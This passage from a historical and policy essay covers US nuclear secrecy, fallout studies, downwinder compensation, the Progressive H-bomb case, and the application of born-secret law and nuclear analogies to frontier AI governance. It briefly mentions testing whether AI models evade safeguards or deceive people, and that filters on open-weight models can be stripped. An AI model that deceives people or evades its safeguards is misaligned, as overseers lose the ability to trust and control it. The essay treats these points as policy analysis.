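The National Cancer Institute tried a different method in a study that Congress ordered in 1982 and the institute published in 1997. Its scientists used weather records and old fallout measurements, many taken with sheets of sticky film, to estimate how much iodine-131 from the Nevada tests had landed in each county of the mainland United States. They then modelled how much of it cows ate, how much passed into the milk, and how much milk people of different ages drank. They estimated that the average thyroid dose was about 2 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed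 radiation). Young children received several times as much as adults because they drank more milk and had smaller thyroids.

The institute estimated that these doses would eventually cause about 49,000 cases of thyroid cancer, but the true number could be from 11,300 to 212,000. The range is wide because both the doses and the risk from a given dose are uncertain. Most people survive thyroid cancer, so deaths would be far fewer. The Institute of Medicine, which reviewed the work in 1999, thought the national average was reasonable but the county figures were too uncertain to estimate any one person's risk from them.

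Results from other places are smaller or less clear:

- **Hanford.** Iodine-131 accounted for more than 90 percent of the public's dose, according to the National Academies' *Hanford Site History*. A study of 3,440 people who had been children nearby found no more thyroid disease among those with higher estimated doses. Errors in the estimates could have hidden a small effect.
- **The Marshall Islands.** In 2010 National Cancer Institute scientists attributed about 170 cancers, past and future, to fallout. That was under 2 percent of all the cancers they expected in the population, but the share was much higher on Rongelap.
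- **New Mexico.** In 2020 the institute estimated that the first atomic test, in July 1945, had caused perhaps several hundred cancers.

In 2023 a group led by Sébastien Philippe of Princeton used modern reconstructions of 1940s and 1950s weather to map fallout from the New Mexico and Nevada tests. They found that the cloud from the 1945 New Mexico test had reached 46 states within ten days. Their maps show where the fallout landed but not how many people it made ill.

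### How the record came out

The information came out slowly, and mostly because people outside the government asked for it. In February 1986, after requests from activists, the Department of Energy released 19,000 pages on Hanford's early years. The Advisory Committee credits reporters and citizens with spotting the Green Run in those pages. That November, *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs* (1986), a report by the House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power, described 31 experiments on about 695 people. It attracted little attention, perhaps because the plutonium patients were still known only by code numbers.

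In November 1993 the reporter Eileen Welsome named several of the eighteen patients in the *Albuquerque Tribune*. The Secretary of Energy, Hazel O'Leary, was already preparing to open the department's Cold War files, and in December she announced an openness initiative and acknowledged the experiments. Most of the experiments were already known, because medical journals had published many of the studies, and some people replied that none of this was new. But Elmer Allen, the last of the eighteen to be injected, had not learned from any journal that his injection was never meant to help him.

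Clinton gave the Advisory Committee access to secret files in January 1994. The number of publicly known deliberate radiation releases rose from thirteen in late 1993 to several hundred. Even so, the committee could usually find only fragments about any one experiment, often because of neglect rather than concealment. The Department of Energy had 3.2 million cubic feet of records, many of them badly catalogued, in dozens of places.

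In its October 1995 report, the committee said that the greatest harm from the experiments and releases might be the distrust they caused. That is plausible for the tracer studies and the Green Run, which probably injured few people, but not for the miners. The committee also warned that the government could still conduct secret research on people, under some conditions without their consent.

### Compensation

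Nearly 1,200 people who lived downwind of the Nevada tests sued the federal government over some 500 deaths and injuries. In 1984 a trial judge ruled for nine of the first twenty-four claimants, but an appeals court overturned those awards in *Allen v. United States* (Logan, 1987). The law protects the government from suits over decisions that Congress leaves to an agency's judgment, even bad ones, and Congress had left the AEC to decide how to monitor fallout and what to tell people. Judge Logan wrote that the government probably could have made better plans. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case (LSU Law Center, *Atomic Fallout Cases*).

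In 1990 Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which offered $50,000 to people who had lived downwind of nuclear tests, $75,000 to those who had taken part in the tests and $100,000 to uranium miners. Downwinders had to show that they had lived in a listed county at the right time and later had a listed disease. They did not have to prove that fallout had caused it, which nobody can do for a single tumour. Miners had a harder requirement to meet because they had to document how much radon they had breathed. The Advisory Committee proposed accepting a minimum period of work underground instead. In 2000 Congress made one year enough and extended eligibility to mill workers and ore haulers.

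The act had paid out about $2.6 billion when it expired in June 2024. Congress revived it in July 2025 and raised the payment for downwinders to $100,000. The new law covers all of Utah, Idaho and New Mexico, including the people nearest the 1945 test, whom the original act had left out. It also covers uranium workers employed as late as 1990, and residents of parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska who became ill after living near nuclear waste. Claims are due by the end of 2027.

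## The born-secret rule in court and its extension to AI

For more than thirty years, no court had to decide whether the born-secret rule could stop a private citizen from publishing. *Scientific American* cut Bethe's article when the AEC asked, and the centrifuge companies stopped their research. Quist records only one lawsuit against a private party that refused to comply. The government brought it in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Wisconsin with a circulation of about 40,000.

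### How Morland assembled his article

In 1978 the magazine asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer, for an article on nuclear secrecy. Morland had taken a few science courses as an undergraduate and had never held a clearance that gave him access to bomb designs. He spent six months reading, visiting weapons plants and museums, and interviewing officials of the Department of Energy, which had inherited the AEC's control of Restricted Data. He usually told them who he was and what he wanted. When a congressman sent the department questions about plutonium production on Morland's behalf, the department classified the questions. From what he learned, Morland worked out how he thought a hydrogen bomb operated.

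Four physicists at the Argonne laboratory, none of whom had worked on nuclear weapons, reviewed a draft for the magazine and later supported the magazine in court. In *Born Secret*, DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) recall finding serious errors in the draft, but also a couple of ideas that had not occurred to them. The draft gave no sizes or proportions, and they thought only a large, advanced country could use it to build a bomb, at a cost of billions of dollars.

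Most of the four saw no harm in publishing it, but George Stanford worried that publication would take away some of the bomb's mystique and start research that nobody would otherwise have begun. Samuel Day, the managing editor, replied that mystique did not deter governments that could build the bomb and mainly kept the public from asking about the weapon.

Another reviewer passed his copy to a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who sent it to the Department of Energy after the editors refused to drop the article. The editors then submitted the final version themselves and asked the department to check its accuracy. Officials said it contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite the secret parts. The magazine declined, and on 8 March 1979 the government sued.

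### The government's claim and the judge's reasoning

The government admitted that some of Morland's information was public, but argued that he had combined concepts that nobody had published together before. Goodale (1979) explained in *'Born Classified'* that this theory was an unusual basis for an injunction against the press, because the government did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information.

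Combining public facts can reveal something new. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, found that public sources suggested several possible designs for a hydrogen bomb, but none correctly described the American type. A reader of those sources would not have known which design to pursue.

Robert Warren, the federal judge who heard the case, had to decide whether to impose a prior restraint, an order that stops publication instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. In 1931 the Supreme Court had suggested an exception for facts such as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices wrote that the government would have to show direct, immediate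 and irreparable harm.

Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb also takes a large industry and many able scientists. As an example, he cited French physicists of the late 1930s, who left a basic feature of the chain reaction out of an equation, an error no one noticed for about a year. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were historical and no specific statute covered them. He also saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

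His main argument was a "disparity of risk." If he wrongly stopped the article, he would violate important rights, but the mistake could be corrected later. If he wrongly allowed it, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all."

This argument depends heavily on how likely the disaster is. If a judge considers only how bad it would be, even a tiny chance of annihilation could justify almost any censorship. Warren's estimate also shifted. He wrote in his opinion of 26 March that the article "could possibly" help a country move faster, but stated in his findings two days later that publication "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage." A country that used the article would still have needed years to build a bomb, so it is hard to see how the harm was immediate.

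Warren had a better case on the technical details. DeVolpi and colleagues had also thought at first that Morland could criticise secrecy without being so specific. But the editors wanted to show that an outsider could find the supposed secret, and they could hardly do that without including it.

The Federation of American Scientists had urged a settlement, warning that other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, might one day raise the same conflict. Warren offered to appoint a mediation panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge. The parties did not agree, and he issued the injunction.

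### Why the case settled nothing

Parts of the lawsuit itself soon became secret. The magazine's lawyers accepted security clearances and could not tell their clients what they had read. Morland and the editors refused clearances because they would have had to sign agreements limiting what they could publish. A researcher then found a 1956 weapons report on the public shelves of the Los Alamos library, because officials had declassified it by mistake. Warren still refused to lift the injunction. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, his opinion was classified, so the defendants could not read it.

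By suing, the government also abandoned the "no comment" policy that Bradbury had recommended in 1946. The Argonne physicists complained to Senator John Glenn that officials' public affidavits had confirmed Morland's description as essentially correct, which no outsider could have known. The department classified their letter, but a student newspaper at Berkeley published it.

Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, had meanwhile been running a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information. The first entry that the department classified would win. Hansen described his own design in a letter to another senator, without having seen Morland's, and a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September. The government then dropped its case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) in a one-word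 order dated 1 October, and Morland's article came out in November.

Other judges do not have to follow Warren's ruling. It was only a preliminary injunction, meant to last until a trial, and no higher court had ruled on his reasoning. The government argued on appeal that technical information has no First Amendment protection, but the appeals judges never decided the point. DeVolpi and colleagues thought the government had kept its interpretation of the law intact by withdrawing from the case.

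The constitutional doubts therefore remain. The rule can restrain speech before publication, and it covers ideas the government never owned. A writer may also have no way of knowing that a combination of public facts is secret until an official says so. Warren ruled that the law was not too vague as applied to *The Progressive*, but the department had told the editors in advance which article it objected to.

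Officials have since been more cautious. In 2015 they asked the physicist Kenneth Ford to make extensive cuts to his history of the hydrogen bomb. He published it without making most of them, and officials did not try to force the changes or stop the book, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections*.

### The attempt to control cryptography

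In the same years the National Security Agency (NSA) sought similar control over cryptography, the study of codes. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, and it had long dominated the field in the United States. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key secret to unlock it. Two people can then communicate privately without first meeting to agree on a code. Three researchers at MIT produced a practical version the next year.

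In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the engineering society that published much of this research that it might be breaking arms export rules, which covered encryption. The NSA said he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer was worried enough that Hellman presented his students' papers for them at a conference that autumn.

In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventions under a peacetime successor to the law that Gross studied. One was an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and the other was a voice scrambler by a group in Seattle. The inventors protested publicly, and the government lifted the orders within months. In May 1978 the Justice Department's legal office concluded that it was unconstitutional to use the export rules to make private scientists get permission before publishing cryptographic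 ideas.

Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, wanted firmer authority over cryptography and raised the possibility of a law giving the agency the kind of control that the Department of Energy had over atomic research. In January 1979, two months before the *Progressive* case, he argued in a speech that unrestricted publication could harm national security because foreign governments might learn to make codes that the NSA could not break, or to break American ones.

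Congress did not pass such a law. Instead, at the NSA's request, an association of universities set up a study group, which in 1981 recommended voluntary review. Researchers could send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes but not require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The arrangement resembled Breit's in 1940, but Breit's reason was the war, and his reviewers were the authors' own colleagues.

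Open research continued, and public-key methods now protect websites, card payments and private messages. In 1997 the British government revealed that mathematicians at its codebreaking agency had discovered these methods first, in the early 1970s, and kept them secret. By 2003 the NSA trusted open research enough to approve a published cipher, designed by two Belgians, for top-secret American documents.

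Inman's concern was still reasonable, since strong encryption also protects spies, criminals and hostile governments. Outsiders cannot measure what the NSA lost, because that is secret too. But publishing a good cipher helps protect banks and ordinary people, and publishing a bomb design has no comparable benefit. The NSA also had no material like uranium to guard, so anyone with a computer could use a method once it was public.

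### Could an AI model's answer be born secret?

An AI model can combine scattered public facts into something new, as Morland did, and can do it in minutes for anyone who asks. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, argue that the born-secret rule may apply to such a model. If its answer explains how to build a nuclear weapon, the developer may have communicated Restricted Data, even if every source was public. They add that the government could subpoena developers to examine suspect outputs.

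Zhang and Henderson distinguish open-weight models from models that developers keep on their own computers. A developer that keeps its model can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. But anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and remove the filters. They suggest that if users can extract nuclear secrets from those parameters, the model itself, or the part that holds the secrets, might be Restricted Data from the moment it acquires them in training.

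Zhang and Henderson also cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976, using public information, to show that plutonium needed stronger safeguards. They say the government classified his paper. Nobody built the bomb, so the paper is stronger evidence that a student could produce a plausible design than that the design would have worked. They expected the legal risk to grow as models approached the level of a physics student like Phillips, and the strongest models are now well past that level.

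Suppose a chemist without a clearance asks a commercial model to read several hundred published papers on industrial filters and suggest a better barrier for enriching uranium. The model combines findings from three unrelated fields into a new suggestion that would work. Like the college chemist's barrier in the 1947 example, the answer falls within the definition of Restricted Data. If a court accepts Warren's reasoning, its public sources do not exempt it, and no official has declassified it. On a strict reading, it becomes Restricted Data on the company's computers before the chemist sees it.

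Nobody has broken the law at that point. Quist explains that the law forbids communicating Restricted Data to unauthorised people, not generating it. But the company's system then sends the answer to the chemist, who is unauthorised. If she emails it to a colleague, she communicates it too.

Only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can classify privately generated information, which complicates this reading. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Can information generated by private entities* also requires the department to publish a notice, though the notice need not give details. Neither official knows that the chemist's answer exists, so a company could argue that the answer was not yet secret when its system sent it. That argument would be weaker if the model had reproduced something the government had already classified.

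### Intent, speech and enforcement

The government would also have to meet the Act's test of intent or "reason to believe," which Zhang and Henderson think would be easy. They read Warren as inferring the editors' "reason to believe" from the danger of the article itself. AI companies have also warned publicly about such risks. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that models were substantially closer to posing real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

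This reading leaves out Warren's findings that officials telephoned the editors and then visited them to explain why this particular article would help other countries. A general warning about future models is much weaker evidence that a company knew about one answer its model gave to one chemist. Warren was also deciding whether to stop a publication, not whether to convict anyone of a crime. The company's legal position would change if the department showed it a dangerous answer and the company left the model as it was.

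Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was protected speech, but the full court withdrew the opinion before rehearing the case. Even if the ruling had stood, developers of open-weight models could not rely on the comparison, because programmers read source code to exchange ideas and nobody can read a model's parameters that way. The chemist's answer also has less political value than Morland's article, which criticised the government. On the other hand, Warren restrained one finished text, while an order against a whole model would restrict an unlimited number of answers that nobody has yet read, most of them harmless.

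Enforcement would be hardest for open-weight models. The government could not recall copies people had already downloaded, just as it could not recall Hansen's letter. A developer could not easily delete the secret part either, since a model's knowledge is generally spread across many parameters. American secrecy law is also hard to enforce against developers abroad. For models that companies keep on their own computers, filters are practical but imperfect, and officials who told a company which answers to block would be confirming which ones were right.

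Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and give smaller developers a way to have their models evaluated. They also point out that the law may override state rules on the same subject, such as the nuclear parts of a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. They end by asking whether restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people can use models to reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest that intervening at later stages might work better. That point is strong for nuclear weapons, because a person with a perfect design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium.

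### The ATOMIC Act

A bill before Congress is more modest. It would have the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, set up a programme to test advanced AI models for nuclear risks. Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act*, or ATOMIC Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 27 July 2026.

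According to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the programme would use the Department of Energy's national laboratories to test whether models reveal sensitive nuclear information, evade their safeguards or deceive people. Developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years would have to give the testers access. The department would report to Congress within a year and then annually, and the programme would last seven years.

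According to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026), the bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes helping someone acquire a nuclear weapon unlawfully, losing control of nuclear weapons or facilities, and "the generation of restricted data." The last item is broader than the prohibition in existing law because it covers answers that a model produces but nobody outside the laboratory sees. That makes sense for a testing programme, which should find such answers before the public does, and a Maloy aide said the bill was about research, not guardrails.

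National laboratories are well suited to the work because their staff already have clearances and know which answers are correct. The bill would not settle whether a model's answer or its parameters are legally Restricted Data, and it might not cover smaller developers.

The bill went to the House science committee (ExchangeMonitor, *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee*, 2026) and had shown no sign of further progress by early December. It was not among the six bills, mostly on civilian nuclear power, whose passage the House Committee on Energy and Commerce announced in a press release on 9 November (*Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills*). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

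## Nuclear models for AI and the objections to them

The ATOMIC Act would have nuclear laboratories test AI models for nuclear risks. Other proposals go much further and would govern AI itself with institutions from the early atomic age.

Nuclear models for AI followed several years of historical research. Zaidi and Dafoe studied the talks on international control because great powers had seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race in a new technology, and influential Americans had considered giving up a monopoly. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, looked mainly at the wartime projects. All five major powers of the Second World War tried to build a bomb, so he could compare where each one got stuck. Neither study offered the bomb as a template. Ord compared its history to an account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land," and Zaidi and Dafoe warned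 that it was a single case in which one large shock could have changed the outcome.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The earlier works often studied the 1940s, while later ones focused more on institutions created afterwards, such as the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under the treaty, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and most others gave up the right to have them.

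### A crash project or public ownership

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). MeriTalk reported that this was the top recommendation of 32 and that the commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people across all cognitive domains.

The wartime record gives the idea some support. By Ord's figures, the American bomb programme spent about $15 million in the three years before the government fully committed to it, and $1.8 billion in the three years after. If the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting military advantage, letting private companies set the pace could be a serious mistake.

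But the bomb project was short of money until the government funded it, whereas AI companies have private investors. Zaidi and Dafoe expect these companies to keep advancing the science whatever governments do. The commission also did not propose a state monopoly. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports that leading AI companies would get long-term contracts and funding. They would presumably keep their models, whereas Groves's contractors ran plants that the government owned.

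The case for racing also depends on how close the rival is. The essay *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the commission's evidence threadbare. Fear of a German bomb drove much of the Manhattan Project, but the German programme turned out to be far behind.

Others want public ownership because they distrust the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that the government should own half of each large AI company. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, would take the companies without paying for them. He sees this as a question of sovereignty, because a few owners control what he considers a weapon of mass destruction. Some of the companies' employees think AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. If he might be right, it is hard to justify letting a company's owners decide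 how much of that risk everyone else bears.

Ackerman wants to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct some private production for national defence. The 1946 Act is a poor precedent for confiscation, because under it the government had to compensate people whose patents and fissionable material it took, and the US Constitution requires compensation too. Congress could also argue in 1946 that taxpayers had already paid for the plants, whereas private investors paid for most of the AI industry.

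Public ownership alone would not make AI safe. The government owned Hanford when the plant released radioactive iodine over its neighbours. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of AI companies, who can release a model that others might use to harm millions of people, with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. She thinks the nuclear analogy usefully shows the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Nationalising the companies could simply move that responsibility to the president.

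### Federal licences or competitive markets

The 1954 Act offers a model for AI that leaves companies in private hands. Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic argue in The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) that the Act let companies develop nuclear technology under a single federal regulator, and that this helped the United States lead the field safely. AI companies would pay for their own research and know which rules applied to them, and the regulator could stop a dangerous system before it operated.

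The Atomic Energy Commission's record is less encouraging than advocates of nuclear models for AI suggest. The commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and an AI licensing agency would need to avoid combining those roles. It would also have to act earlier than a reactor regulator, because the commission could order a running reactor to shut down, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

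In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes state ownership in any form, including "soft" nationalisation, in which the government takes shares or a portion of the profits. He argues that markets discover which ideas work by letting many companies try different ones, while officials who co-owned AI companies would have to choose which firms and designs deserved support. He also worries about freedom of speech. He would deal with concerns about AI through taxes or regulations that apply generally.

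Nuclear history partly supports him, since the first proposals for subsidised reactors all used designs the AEC was already developing. But his argument is stronger against state ownership than against safety licences. Competition can also reward a company for skipping an expensive test, especially if most of the harm would fall on people who are not its customers.

### A new international authority

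*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) revives the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of one international body that controls a dangerous technology. Its reasoning is close to that of the consultants in 1946. If countries may train some advanced models but not others, inspectors have to find out what each large computer cluster is training. If only the international body may own such clusters, any other cluster is a violation, whatever its owner uses it for. The body would need to control the supply of advanced chips, as the authority proposed in 1946 would have needed to control uranium.

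The three political scientists suggest ways to keep the body from abusing its power. Several governments could each hold a digital key, with every key needed to start a large training run. Governments could also put the computers where any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons. AI might also suit a monopoly better than nuclear technology did. If larger projects keep gaining an advantage over smaller ones, a well-funded international project could get so far ahead that others would stop trying to catch up.

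The risks are large. A group of states might capture the body and shut others out, and poorer countries would have good reason to expect this. The original plan also failed even though only one country had the bomb and hardly any country had a nuclear industry to give up. Many countries now have AI industries and militaries that use AI.

Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore consider a version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty more feasible. The leading powers would keep advanced AI, agree on rules for using it and stop it from spreading. Hatz describes a related plan, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), in which member countries would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and deny chips to countries that stayed out. Leading powers might accept such an arrangement because it preserves their position, which other countries could resent.

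It would reduce the danger much less if the members kept racing each other. The nuclear arms race made less sense once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after any attack. More warheads then added little, which made it easier to agree on limits. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having.

### How similar the technologies need to be

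Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject comparing AI to nuclear technology for three reasons. AI has uses across the economy, while the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is as a weapon. AI has no input that governments can withhold as effectively as plutonium or enriched uranium. And even one old atomic bomb changes a country's position in the world, whereas the value of AI depends on how good it is. They concede that superintelligence could weaken the third reason by giving its creator a lasting advantage.

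Hatz answers such critics by pointing out that many of the 43 works do not depend on the two technologies being very similar. Some borrow concepts, as when Hendrycks and others (2025) adapted nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction," in which countries threaten to sabotage the AI infrastructure of any rival that tries to dominate the rest. Others use nuclear history as a warning or as evidence that governments have seriously considered radical plans before.

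Her defence is convincing for historical research but gives little support to proposals that copy a nuclear institution. Horowitz and Kahn mainly attack such proposals, and would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company generally needs FDA approval before selling a new drug, so following the FDA rather than the AEC would still leave open whether AI companies should need permission to release a model.

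Gibbons is more worried about the use of the Manhattan Project as a slogan. US Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. She thinks that the government needs time to address the threats from advanced AI and that a crash project would leave it less time.

### Ownership, secrecy and clearances

State ownership was practical in 1946 because the government already owned the plants and there was almost no private nuclear industry to displace. Private companies, by contrast, do most AI development, and people use their products around the world. The United States could buy or seize its own AI companies, but foreign companies would continue developing AI, and anyone who had already downloaded an open-weight model could keep using it.

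Nuclear secrecy worked as well as it did partly because a leak was not enough to make a bomb. Even after Fuchs's leaks, Soviet engineers needed years to make the plutonium. Someone who steals an AI model's parameters has the finished product and needs only enough computing power to run it. Secrecy is therefore more valuable for AI parameters than it was for bomb designs, but a lapse is also more damaging, because one successful theft could undo it.

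The ideas behind the models are even harder to protect, since researchers around the world already know many of them. Hatz reports Ord's view that key ideas would leak even from a project as secure as Los Alamos, and that rivals would stay close behind. He therefore argues against leaving safety research until just before someone builds very powerful AI, because the leader would have little time for it.

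Zaidi and Dafoe also blame secrecy for bad decisions within the American government. Groves could dismiss people who doubted his forecast of a long monopoly by pointing to what they did not know, and secrecy rules kept Bush, Conant and Szilard from challenging him effectively. In January 1946, military planners drew up a plan to attack 17 Soviet cities that called for 196 atomic bombs, half of them in reserve. At the end of that year, the United States had fewer than ten. Officials running a secret AI project could similarly misjudge a rival's progress or their own.

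The AEC could run a clearance system because nearly everyone who needed its secrets worked for it or for one of its contractors. AI companies could similarly clear the employees who can copy a model's parameters, since each company can keep that group small. Clearing everyone who understands how to train an advanced model would be much harder, because these people also work at universities and in other countries. Excluding foreign researchers could also repeat Bush's mistake of 1940, when he kept foreign-born scientists off his committees.

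### Chips as a counterpart to uranium

Like the rich uranium ore that Groves tried to buy up, advanced chips come from only a few places. Horowitz and Kahn note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their production and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Hatz cites a 2024 study by Sastry and others, who argue that this concentration gives governments leverage over AI, because chips are physical objects, unlike data and algorithms, which anyone can copy.

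Chips are easier to control than uranium in one way. A survey can miss uranium deposits, as Groves's missed the ore in Saxony, but a country that cannot buy chips has to build an industry that can make them.

In other ways, chips are harder to control than nuclear material. They give off no radiation to help inspectors find them, and smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of NVIDIA's best chips to China. Many ordinary businesses also need chips, so withholding them can do a lot of economic damage. Running a finished model takes far less equipment than training one, so chip controls can do more to slow the training of new models than to stop existing ones from spreading.

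Better methods can gradually weaken control over any input. Engineers gave up on enriching uranium with centrifuges during the war, but small Soviet and American teams later made the method work with fairly minor changes, and Ord says it became about fifty times as efficient as the others. AI is becoming more efficient in a similar way, but faster. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an image-recognition model to a given standard halves every six months. At that rate, the same result takes one sixty-fourth as much computing after three years. The most advanced models still use more computing than their predecessors, so chip controls might keep a country from the frontier but not from abilities that were at the frontier a few years earlier.

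Controlling uranium did not work for long either, although Ord estimates that the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war. Horowitz and Kahn think Chinese companies could eventually match today's chip-makers, partly because export controls give them a reason to try. That is a good reason not to expect chips to support a permanent monopoly. But controlling an input can be useful even if a rival will find a substitute. The shortage of uranium slowed the Soviet project, and Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can also delay rivals.

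### What inspectors could check

Nuclear inspectors can look for missing material by measuring a plant's uranium and plutonium and comparing the amounts with its records. This method would not work for a copied AI model, because copying leaves the original in place. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but they could not determine from the count whether the chips had trained a medical model or one that designs weapons.

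Rules based on hardware could avoid some of this difficulty. Hatz describes a 2023 study of nuclear treaties in which Baker thought verification might become about as manageable for AI as it was for nuclear weapons if governments focused on chips and developed the methods in advance. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it would be easier to ban all computing above a certain speed than to separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. But a developer could evade such a limit by training more slowly or spreading the work over several sites.

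The strongest countries might refuse inspection even if the technical methods for it were good. Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms control treaties since 1868 and found no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on the development of a powerful weapon for which they had no substitute. The great powers that joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons already had nuclear weapons, and the treaty contained no inspection system. IAEA inspections also apply mainly to countries without nuclear weapons.

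Critics of the analogy sometimes say that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Röhrlich replies in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disputes about where that line was. Governments had to negotiate it, and they adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable. A blurred line therefore need not rule out an agreement on AI. But once nuclear negotiators had settled on a line, inspectors could measure nuclear material, while for AI they might have only the chips to inspect.

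### Four years and three months

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted just over four years. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models available to the public. The two figures measure different things, so the second does not imply that a state monopoly over AI would last about three months.

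Raschka used an index that puts the test results of older and newer models on a common scale. Kimi scored 337, and the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The first publicly available closed model to score at least 337 was Claude Fable 5.1, released 93 days before Raschka's comparison. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi's parameters came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

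| | Bomb monopoly | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Who was catching up | A rival government | Developers who publish their models' parameters |
| What counted as catching up | Exploding a first bomb | Matching a score that a closed model had already reached |
| Who had the ability afterwards | That government | Anyone with enough computing power |
| What the leader had by then | More bombs of broadly the same kind | A more capable model |

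The lag is a poor guide to the race between governments. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, and a government might keep such a model to itself for longer. A closer counterpart to the bomb monopoly would be the time between one country first building a model with a particular dangerous ability and a rival doing so.

The size of the lag also depends on the test. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. This may be because developers can prepare for public tests. If so, open-weight models may be further behind on unfamiliar work than Raschka's figure suggests.

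Even so, the open-weight lag is the more useful number for keeping a dangerous ability from the public. The Soviet test gave the bomb to one more government, which others could hope to deter, whereas an open-weight model also gives its abilities to criminals and hobbyists. Congress took almost a year after Hiroshima to pass the 1946 Act. If restricting today's best model took as long and the lag stayed near three months, people could have been downloading an equivalent for about nine months before the law passed, quite possibly from a developer in China that the law could not reach.

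## US government control of frontier AI in 2026

In 2026 the US government began to restrict some of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, without a new law from Congress. It used an export order, a voluntary review of new models and, according to press reports, private requests to companies. Officials now influence when some models come out, who can use them and what research the companies do. Private firms still own the models, so this is not a state monopoly like the one Congress created over nuclear technology in 1946.

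### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both used the same underlying model. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners, for defending computer systems. Anthropic said Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled experts.

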